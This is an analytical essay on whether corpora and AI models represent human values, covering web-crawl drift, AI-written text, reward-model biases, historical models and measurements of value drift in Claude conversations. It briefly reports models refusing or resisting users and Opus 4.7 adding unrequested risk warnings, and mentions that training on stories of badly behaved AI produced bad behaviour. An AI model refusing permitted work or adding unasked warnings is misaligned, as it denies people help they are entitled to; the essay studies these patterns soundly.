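University librarians didn't aim to represent people either, but their separate choices partly evened out. A single developer sets the weight of each source in a model's corpus and may change the weights for the next model. But the developer knows the weights exactly, and could remove one cause of composition effects by publishing them and keeping them fixed from one model to the next, which isn't possible with Google's data.

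### Three corpora since 2013

The crawl changes over time even when the weights and filters are fixed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured this change in FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2022) and Nemotron-CC (2024). All three come from Common Crawl but use different filters, so a trend that appears in all of them is unlikely to be caused by one filter.

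The researchers grouped the documents by year and compared each year with 2013. In all three corpora, documents became longer and their text easier to compress, which means it became more repetitive or predictable. The mix of topics, the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the average meaning of the documents moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, which represent each document as a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar numbers. They averaged these lists for each year and measured how far the average had moved.

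The sharpest change came in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the sites on Alexa's list of the million most popular. Common Crawl gained a large new supply of text from one year to the next, as Google's books collection did when publishers' files replaced library scans.

The main evidence that the wider crawl caused the jump is the timing. Researchers can test this explanation in a way they couldn't with Google's books, because web corpora usually record each page's address. They could track only the sites that appear both before and after 2017, and any change that remained couldn't come from the added sites. This should remove much of the composition effect, since Ostendorff found that about half of the variation in pages' quality and topic scores is between sites rather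 than within them. It wouldn't remove changes in what a site publishes, such as a newspaper adding a shopping section.

Distances between embeddings are hard to interpret on their own, so Thomas and colleagues compared the drift over time with the distances between the corpora in 2013. A single corpus drifted about as far as DCLM was from Nemotron-CC, and about half as far as FineWeb-Edu was from DCLM. A decade of drift can therefore change a corpus about as much as switching to another team's filters. This is a large change for anyone who treats the corpus as a stable sample, but all three corpora come from the same crawls, so they may never have been very far apart.

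The filters don't seem to explain the drift. The average quality scores of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM stayed nearly constant, and Nemotron-CC's changed noticeably only in the last two years. The remaining explanations are changes in what people publish and in which pages the crawler saves, and the measurements don't separate the two. Grouping pages by crawl year also counts some old writing as new. Dodge and colleagues estimated from Internet Archive records that about 8% of the pages in C4's 2019 snapshot were written before 2011.

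The drift is large enough to affect models. Thomas and colleagues trained a small model on each year's text and tested how well it predicted the text of every other year. With L(s, t) as the error of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they calculated

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting the error of the model trained on the test year corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The extra error grew steadily with the gap between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round.

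Models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb data usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better than models trained on all earlier data, but this did not hold for scientific preprints. The researchers therefore suggest that developers keep some older text but give it less weight. This is sensible for improving performance, but if developers do it, each new model will learn from a different period, and people who wrote mainly in the early years of the web will gradually make up a smaller share of the corpus.

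### Scanned books

How books are collected for a training corpus strongly affects which authors it includes. Books3, a collection that several developers used, seems to come from a file of pirated e-books. Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. Many people wanted to read these books, but university libraries had less reason to buy them.

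Harvard's Institutional Books, released in 2025, has nearly the opposite bias. It contains 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes (about 242 billion tokens) that Google scanned from Harvard's library. The selection reflects a century or more of one university's buying decisions. A model trained mostly on these volumes would learn much more about the duties of a Victorian gentleman than about those of a nurse today.

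Unlike the Ngram files, though, Institutional Books includes the full text of each volume with its catalogue information, so researchers studying values can separate the composition effect from changes in usage. The results would describe only Harvard's holdings, but they could show how much of a decline in a word like "duty" came from changes in the mix of books.

### Text that no person wrote

Computers were producing text for the web long before chatbots. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents there come from offices that require a language other than English, and many of those are probably machine translations. A machine translation follows something a person wrote, while a chatbot can produce a whole page from a one-line request.

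Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability that a document was AI-generated stayed flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions common in chatbot output, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", also rose sharply then. Detectors make mistakes, and people use these expressions too, but it is hard to explain the timing of both rises without AI. The longer trends in topic and wording began well before 2022, so AI-written text can't have started them, though it may have sped them up.

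Text written by chatbots affects premise 2, that the texts represent the people whose values a study claims to describe. If chatbots write a growing share of the web and often praise "compassion", the word will become more common even if people care about compassion no more than before. Removing duplicates does little to prevent this, because a chatbot can word the same idea differently on every page.

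Google Books also contains AI-written books. 404 Media's *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage* describes how a search for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's answers, returned dozens of books. Some were about AI and quoted the phrase, but most of those in the first eight pages of results seemed to be AI-written and about other subjects. Boing Boing's *Google Books ingesting the AI-generated rubbish* quotes Google's April 2024 reply that none of the identified books "have factored into Ngram viewer results".

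That reassurance is limited because the Ngram data available at the time ended in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and could hardly have included the books. Google has since added newer data. Its statement also covered only the books the reporter had found, and the search would have missed any book whose publisher had deleted the telltale phrase. When asked whether it would exclude such books in future, Google said only that it would "continue to evaluate" its approach.

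A rise in "delve" could also mean that people have picked the word up from chatbots. Written text can't show whether they have, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it. For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) therefore collected 22 million words of unscripted speech from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, from before and after 2022, and counted words that chatbots are known to overuse.

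Of the 34 words on Anderson and colleagues' list, 20 occurred in the podcasts. The frequency of these words rose by about 23%, in a weighted average that favors more common words, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" declined, and the rise in "delve" was too small to rule out chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the increase or whether the language was changing anyway.

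A change in the mix of podcasts may account for part of the 23% rise. The researchers used equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022, but episode lengths differed, and Lex Fridman's podcast grew from 21% of the words to 31%. If its speakers used the listed words twice as often as those on the other podcasts, this alone would raise the total by about 8%. Producing the whole 23% would require them to use the words nearly six times as often, which is unlikely. Subject matter is another possible cause. "Align" rose from 19 to 26 per million, and after 2022 guests on technology podcasts had good reason to talk about aligning AI with human values, whether or not they had used a chatbot.

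## Whose values a model takes from its corpus

The claim that a language model trained on most of the available text represents human values could mean three different things. The model might be able to predict what people with many different value systems would write, such as a Catholic bishop or a libertarian blogger. Its answers might favour some values by default, when the prompt doesn't specify whose answer the user wants. Or its default answers might match those of a particular population, such as American adults or everyone alive.

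A model may be able to describe a group's values without expressing them by default, and its default values may not match those of any particular population. Similarly, a diplomat can explain the morality of a dozen countries while holding that of only one, and may not be typical even of that country. Researchers can test whether a model can describe a group's values by asking it to answer as that group, and can find its default values by asking the same questions without specifying a group. To claim that the default matches a population's values, they also need to know what that population thinks.

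### Why a model is not a word counter

A word count gives one figure for a whole corpus, but a language model learns which words tend to follow a given context. It can therefore complete "The vicar thought that divorce was" differently from "The divorce lawyer thought that divorce was".

As a simplification, suppose each passage in the corpus comes from some group of writers g, whose share of the corpus is w_g. The probability of an answer a after a context c is then

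P(a | c) = Σ P(g | c) × P(a | c, g), where P(g | c) ∝ w_g × P(c | g)

P(g | c) is the probability that a member of group g wrote the context c. It depends on the group's share of the corpus and on how often its members write text like c.

Suppose group A wrote 95% of a corpus and group B wrote 5%, and that 80% of A's writers approve of some practice, as do 20% of B's. With no clue about the writer, the default prediction is 77% approval. If the prompt includes a phrase that is 200 times as common in B's writing as in A's, the probability that the writer is from B rises from 5% to 91%, and predicted approval falls to 25%. If B had written half the corpus, the default would have been 50% and the prediction after the phrase 20%. The groups' shares therefore affect the default much more than they affect what a good prompt can elicit.

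This fails when filters have removed almost all of a group's text. If B's share were 0.5%, the same phrase would lead the model to assign even odds to the two groups and predict 50% approval. The model would also have had little text from which to learn what B's members think.

Models seem to pick up several kinds of morality from their training text, even though they don't sort it into labelled groups. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models internally represent the five concerns of moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It found that models represent all five separately after pretraining alone, and that post-training rearranges these representations but doesn't create them. This supports the claim that models have learned many value systems, but it isn't evidence that they favour any of them, since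 predicting both a sermon and a union leaflet requires these distinctions.

### Prompting as reweighting

Asking a model to answer as a member of some group resembles reweighting a corpus so that the group's writing counts for more than its share, but it doesn't require retraining the model. However, nobody knows what weights a prompt produces, whereas a researcher who reweights a corpus chooses them.

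*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can imitate particular writers and sources from the past. It has 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts dated 1831 to 1930, each with a description of the writer or source to imitate. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves in his book, while a British commission of 1882 credited Macaulay. A model that reproduces only a general view of the period could easily choose the wrong answer.

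For questions that ask for a passage of writing, another AI model scored each answer by comparing it with genuine and false alternatives, on a scale where a genuine passage averages 90.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing a passage | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
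| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong descriptions | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Models have improved quickly at writing in the style of a given period. An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), found that showing a model examples of period prose didn't make it write in a consistent period style, though fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples worked fairly well. GPT-6 Astra usually comes within four years of the requested date without fine-tuning.

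Underwood and colleagues tested how much the description of the writer contributes by shuffling the descriptions among the questions (the row with wrong descriptions). GPT-5.4's score for writing passages fell by 14 points, so the model does use the descriptions, but it kept four-fifths of its score. The shuffled descriptions all came from the same century, so a good part of the score probably reflects skill at writing old-fashioned English rather than knowledge of how a particular kind of person thought.

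The remaining errors are a problem for anyone studying values. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate how old prose differs from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where no novelist of the time would have used them, and women become implausibly pious. Such a model would probably overstate how much attitudes to religion have changed since 1880. The models are often capable of doing better. When researchers showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to genuine ones, the models picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time.

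Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured how far prompts could move ten broad values, such as tradition and power, in two small open models. They set a threshold based on typical differences between national populations. On held-out data, prompting alone moved the value past this threshold in 17 of 20 cases. It fell just short for tradition in both models and security in one.

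Shifting a model's average answer is easier than reproducing a group's range of views, though. Suppose 60% of a group approve of something. A model that plays 100 members of the group and approves every time matches the majority view but misses the minority. Underwood and colleagues warn that compressing many documents into one model may flatten such differences. Anyone who uses prompts to simulate a population should therefore compare both the average and the spread of the answers with real data.

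### A lean that survives preference training

Developers often shape a chatbot's default answers with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They usually make it by further training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. One would expect the reward model's scores to reflect those people's values.

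Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's scores also depend on which language model it was built on. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst.

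The researchers then compared words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, with words for communion, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships. When ranking answers to "the greatest thing", Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". In one pair of models built by the same developer with the same preference data, the Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

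These leans are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

To find out where the difference began, Christian and colleagues looked at the underlying language models. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, they scored the word as

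½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The score is high for words that Llama is more likely to produce than Gemma, and low for words that Gemma is more likely to produce. Multiplying by the average probability stops words that neither model would ever produce from dominating the list. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller versions, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

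Those 21 comparisons used model versions that had already been through each company's post-training. A pair of purely pretrained models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same split between agency and communion, which is better evidence that the split is inherited from pretraining.

The team also trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. In one such pair, the gap between the models narrowed only during the first third of training. More preference data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, which became small at about 100,000 comparisons. But models that started from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training.

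So a default can come from pretraining and survive a good deal of later training, but it's unclear which texts produced it. Llama and Gemma differ in vocabulary, architecture and training methods as well as in their training text. Even if the text is responsible, the cause could be a filter, a mixing weight or one large added source, and Christian and colleagues didn't compare the two corpora. To identify the cause, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models on different text.

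### Comparing models with surveys

Researchers began comparing models' answers with opinion surveys on a large scale in 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American polls to several models. The gap between the models' answers and the public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Durmus and colleagues then used international surveys in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the model was asked to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved closer to that country's opinions but sometimes reflected stereotypes. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues found that the more a population's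 culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that population's.

All three studies found that the models' default values leaned towards some groups and did not match those of humanity as a whole. Those models are now several generations old, but the result from September 2026 is no closer to a match.

Zhang and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. They converted both sets of answers into scores for the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Most of the leading models came closest to the rarest type, which made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on excitement, power and independence.

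The exact distances are uncertain because five language models decided which values each survey question measures. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although the theory's value of benevolence concerns the welfare of people close to us. The same links apply to the human answers, so the comparison is still fair, but the names of the values may be misleading.

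The other difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues compare two different kinds of variation. They put each question to the models in 625 imagined situations, with different levels of economic pressure, social expectation, risk and hierarchy. The human respondents answered once, about their own lives. The finding that many models' answers vary less than those of any national population therefore compares how much one model's answers change between situations with how much answers differ between people. These two amounts needn't be similar even for human beings.

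The study also sets out a regression to explain why defaults differ between models. For each of the ten values it has the form

default = β₀ + β₁ × log(size) + β₂ × stage + β₃ × family + error

"Size" is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. "Stage" is 0 for a model that has only been pretrained and 1 for one that has also been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. "Family" is the model's series, such as Llama or Qwen. The paper doesn't report the coefficients, which would show how much each factor moves the default.

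The coefficients wouldn't isolate the effect of the corpus, because a model's family combines the effects of its training text, its architecture and its developer's methods. The equation also assumes that instruction tuning has the same effect in every family, but in the study's own comparisons, tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average and earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. If tuning raised a value by 0.2 in one family and lowered it by 0.2 in another of the same size, the tuning coefficient, β₂, would be zero.

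### Changing the data and holding the rest fixed

The best evidence about how a corpus's make-up affects a model comes from training the same model on different data. *Rewriting History* (2025) says that most research on the make-up of pretraining data has aimed to improve performance rather than explain behaviour. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), open training runs rarely include controlled experiments, perhaps because developers fear side effects. The paper describes including several experiments in one run of a small open model, where training went almost exactly as it had without them.

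*LECAT* (2026) shows how to build such an experiment for beliefs about groups of people. The researchers invented a group called "valins", generated text that describes them as poor, and mixed it into a large set of simple stories. They trained a small model from scratch on the mixture. Nobody had written about valins before, so anything the model associates with them must come from the added text. If the group were real, the associations could also come from the rest of the corpus. Researchers could use the same design to vary the share of texts that call valins poor and measure how the model's default description of them changes.

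Experiments with real values have so far added documents on one subject. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems made models behave the same way, and that the effect lasted through post-training. Because those documents described AI systems, the finding provides little evidence about whether a model adopts the values of the people who wrote most of its corpus.

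Near the end of pretraining, the animal study adds text favourable to animals, then tests whether the resulting compassion survives further training on unrelated material. It compares full documents with short instructions and answers. The documents supplied about 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers about 0.19 million, so if the compassion produced by one form lasts longer, the cause might be the 27-fold difference in quantity.

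Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closest to testing shares directly, although they varied post-training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and trained three pretrained models on each. They measured the result as

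agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If a model simply reproduced its data, a training set with 70% of one group's answers would lead to an agreement of 0.7 with that group.

On questions that the training had covered, every model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so it was not just a result of counting each model's most likely answer, which treats an answer with 70% probability as if the model always chose it. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and agreement then followed the shares in the training data fairly closely. The same training data can therefore lead to different defaults depending on whether the model reasons first.

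Training on one group's answers also moved the models towards that group on questions the training hadn't covered. This effect was smaller, and it levelled off once the group's share went below 30% or above 70%. So a corpus could shift a model's default on subjects it hardly covers.

These figures may not hold for a pretraining corpus. Liu and colleagues trained on direct answers to survey questions, whereas people on the web often express opinions in passing, in recipes, reviews and arguments about football. The experiment also gave each group a single view on each question, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 95% one. It shows that groups' shares of the training data can make a model lean toward some groups' views, and that the lean needn't be proportional to those shares. The size of the effect for ordinary web text is still unknown.

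In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a twin that they trained on modern web pages with the same architecture and amount of computation. In the *Chronologic* tests, the pretrained versions had to give a genuine historical passage a higher probability than the false alternatives. Talkie did so for 24.9% of the passages and its twin for 13.6%. The difference must come almost entirely from the data, though much of it may be a matter of style. Levine and colleagues compared the models' abilities but not their values. Giving both models the same moral questions would directly test how far a change of corpus moves a model's defaults.

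### Models of the past

Talkie belongs to a growing group of models trained only on old texts. A forerunner, the *Moral Choice Machine* of Schramowski and colleagues (2020), converted sentences into lists of numbers and checked whether a question such as "Should I kill people?" was closer to a "yes" or a "no". The team trained versions on texts from 1510 to 2009 and found that the ratings of some actions changed with the period. Some of the texts were books and others were news, so genre may explain part of the change.

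In 2024 Varnum and colleagues proposed using models of historical text as simulated participants in psychology experiments. According to Underwood and colleagues, the hope was that such models would capture the shared outlook, or "collective mentality", of the people who wrote the texts. Several teams have since built suitable models. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained one on 54 billion tokens and limited its answers in post-training to words found in historical sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers Classical Chinese.

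Whether such a model recovers a period's values depends first on which years its texts come from. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date of talkie's texts. By default, the model averages over many decades, and later decades weigh more because publishers printed more. When Underwood and colleagues asked for text from a given year, the pretrained version of talkie sounded about 30 years too modern on average, and the chat version about 13.

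Modern material also gets in. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because their filter missed some later texts. They also used present-day Claude models to score and polish its conversation, and an earlier version responded in lists after that training. The pretrained version is therefore better for studying the values of 1930, although it is much harder to question.

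The larger difficulty is premise 2, that the texts represent the people under study. Talkie learned from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *Lüshi-1840* learned from works in a literary language that most Chinese people couldn't read, and only from those that someone had chosen to transcribe and put online. Both corpora, like Google's books, largely omit people who left no writing.

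Existing tests can't detect this gap. The questions in *Chronologic* come largely from Harvard's scanned books, and Levine and colleagues built on the same digitisation project, so a model could get a perfect score by imitating the people who wrote library books. Underwood and colleagues widened the range of authors by searching for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works printed in Bombay and Peking. But they acknowledge that published writing overrepresents the elite, and that a model of people chosen at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test.

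The Polish models show how an elicited answer can differ from a default. Both sizes tested wrote antisemitic newspaper columns when prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a stock hostile caricature of the time, and the larger one imitated a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory statistics. After a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. The models had clearly learned the prejudice of the press, but responses to a prompt that names the subject can't show how often that prejudice appeared in print, let alone how many readers shared it. *Wieszcz-XIX* therefore also counts how often the model mentions an ethnic group after neutral prompts, which is a better measure of the default.

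People who use these models may still treat the output as evidence of what people in the past valued. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk to either talkie or a modern model and predict its moral judgements. The questions came from old polls, including one from 1936 about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support her. Before the conversation, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Talking to talkie lowered participants' rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, which erased the perceived decline. Talking to the modern model lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

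The participants changed their minds, but nobody knows whether their new views were more accurate. The surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert used to test for moral decline don't go back to 1930. A harsh opinion about working wives is also weak evidence of how much people valued honesty. Yakura and colleagues state that a conversation with such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed.

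Early polls could be used to check how closely a model's values match the public's. Gallup was asking Americans moral questions by 1936, a few years after talkie's texts end. A researcher could put the same questions to the pretrained model many times and compare how often it gives each answer with the published percentages. If the results matched on most questions, historians would have some reason to use the model to estimate opinion in 1910, when no polls existed. They would also have to show that print was as close to public opinion then as it was later.

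## Measuring whether a model's values have changed

Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls shows what values it expresses on one date. To find out whether those values have changed, someone has to measure them twice, and a difference between the two scores can come from four sources:

1. The model. Its developer may have retrained it, replaced it or changed the instructions it runs under.
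2. The questions. The tester may have used different prompts, a different answer format or different settings.
3. The users' mix of tasks. If the score comes from real conversations, people may have begun to ask for different things.
4. The scorer. A different person or AI model may have judged the answers, or the same one may have judged them differently.

Only a change in the model is value drift. The other three break premise 1, which requires sampling in the same way each time.

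### A lower score from an identical model

Suppose a chatbot expresses empathy in 30% of personal-advice chats and 2% of coding chats. In the first year, advice makes up 40% of its use and coding 60%, so it expresses empathy in 13.2% of all chats. A year later, advice has fallen to 20% of use and coding has risen to 80%. The overall rate is now 7.6%, a fall of 42%, although the model is the same and expresses empathy as often as before in each kind of chat.

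This is the same composition effect, with tasks in place of genres, and Kitagawa's formula splits the change in the same way. A shift in tasks can also hide real drift. If advice grew from 40% to 62% of use, empathy in advice chats could fall from 30% to 20% while the overall rate stayed at 13.2%.

A change of scorer can be just as misleading. If p is the true rate of some behaviour, the scorer reports

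reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where s is the share of real cases it catches and f is the share of other cases it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is 10%. A scorer that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest reports 9.8%. A newer scorer that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% reports 14%.

If s and f stay the same, the reported change is (s − f) times the true change. The scorer's errors therefore can't produce a false change, but they do shrink a real one. However, s and f can change even if the scorer is the same. For example, if a new version of a chatbot expresses sympathy in fewer words, the scorer may miss more of it.

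### Values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, expresses in real conversations. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one and named the values in Claude's replies, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". The researchers counted anything that seemed to guide a reply as a value, whether or not Claude had stated it. They found 3,307 different values, of which the most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%).

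Many values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Huang and colleagues measured these links with

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_value) × (1 − p_task))

where O is how often a value and a task occurred together, E is how often they would have done so if unrelated, and the two p's are the shares of the data that have that value and that task. This is a good way to rank links within one sample but a poor way to compare samples, because r grows with the amount of data. Twice as many conversations with the same percentages would raise it by 41%.

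The study covers only one week, so it doesn't show whether anything changed over time. But its comparison of three Claude models shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model strongly resisted the user's values, for instance by refusing a request.

| | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
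| Creative writing | 9.4 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Software development | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

(For the two tasks, the first column comes from the main sample, which was 91% 3.5 Sonnet.)

In both tasks that the researchers matched, Opus resisted users slightly less often than the Sonnet models did. Overall, it seems to resist users at least three times as often, but people used it for different work, especially academic papers (17.2% of its tasks) and creative writing (15.3%).

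The mix of tasks may not explain the whole gap. Opus's overall rate is higher than its rate in either matched task, so it must have resisted more than 9.5% of the time, on average, in the other tasks. The published figures don't show how often the Sonnet models resisted there. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is the same. Its strong support for users in creative writing (58.7%, against about 40% for the others) fits that conclusion, but its resistance doesn't.

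To turn this method into a test for drift, Anthropic would need to fix the task categories in advance and report how often each value appears in each one. It would also need to account for the values users express and the kinds of text they request. When users expressed a value and Claude supported them, Claude expressed the same value about 20% of the time, so a rise in "authenticity" might come from users expressing it more often. A prayer that Claude writes on request can count as an expression of "religious devotion", so a sample taken just before Easter might make Claude look more devout.

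The scorer would have to stay the same too. In a check of 80 conversations, human reviewers approved 98.8% of the value labels but only 90% of the labels for support and resistance. That is a high error rate for a category that covers 3% of conversations.

### The follow-up study

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, deals with several of these problems. It covers 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three newer models and 20 languages, and adjusts for task, topic and the values users expressed. A Claude model marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then reduced these marks to four scales, including one from deference to caution and one from warmth to rigour.

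On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.24 towards caution. Opus 4.7 warned users about risks more often without being asked. The gap of 0.33 is real but small compared with the variation between conversations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time.

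All the conversations come from the same two weeks, so changes in the news or the season can't explain the gap. Differences between users still might, because people chose which model to talk to, and those who chose Opus 4.7 may have differed in ways the adjustments missed. Assigning users to models at random would remove this doubt.

Sampling the languages equally also keeps each language's share of the data fixed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so in ordinary usage data its average warmth would rise if more Hindi speakers joined, even if the model hadn't changed. However, the equally weighted average doesn't describe any real population of users, because Dutch counts as much as English.

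The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out two weaknesses. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so a value they barely reflect could change a lot without moving any of them. Also, Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring and was one of the three models under study. If it recognises warmth more easily in its own style than in Opus's, its errors will differ between the models and won't cancel out.

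Subtracting the 2025 results from the 2026 ones can't measure drift, because the scoring method changed. In 2025 the scorer named whatever values it found, while in 2026 a newer scorer checked for values on a list, which probably turns up more of them. Anthropic suggests profiling each model's values before and after its release. To compare those profiles across releases, the company would have to keep the list, the scorer and the four scales the same, or rescore old conversations whenever it changed them.

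### Asking the same questions every time

A simpler way to remove the users' influence is for researchers to write the questions themselves and never change them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find out when a model acquires its values during post-training. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, and selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

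They saved copies of Llama and Qwen models at regular points in training and had each copy answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives the model's value on that topic. The drift between two points in training, t and t′, is

M = v(t′) − v(t)

where v is the average probability of one stance, such as support for immigration.

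Each topic supplies 50 of the 550 questions in every measurement. The prompts therefore work like a corpus with fixed topic shares, so the composition effect is zero by design. Users play no part, and Bhatia and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, so most of any change must come from the training. One small exception is that they added the word "Response:" to the prompts for models that had only been pretrained, so the first measurement in each series used slightly different prompts.

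The largest and fastest changes came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When Llama 3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions, that probability changed by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

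The older ChatGPT model often declined to take sides, and the models trained on its answers learned to do the same. It is debatable whether that is a change in values, because a model that stops answering a question may still lean the same way as before and show it less.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually changed the values set by fine-tuning very little, because the two answers in a typical pair express nearly the same values. When they built pairs whose values clearly differed, this stage could reshape the model's values. Some changes were larger even with ordinary pairs. For example, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca did for immigration.

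Using a fixed set of questions has drawbacks. A prompt about a current law will mean something else in ten years, and models' performance also varies with the age of the text, as Thomas and colleagues found for web pages. Published prompts may end up in later training corpora, where a new model can learn good answers to those particular questions. Five hundred opinion questions also leave out most of what people use a chatbot for, so a model could give the same views on abortion every year while responding much less warmly to bereaved people.

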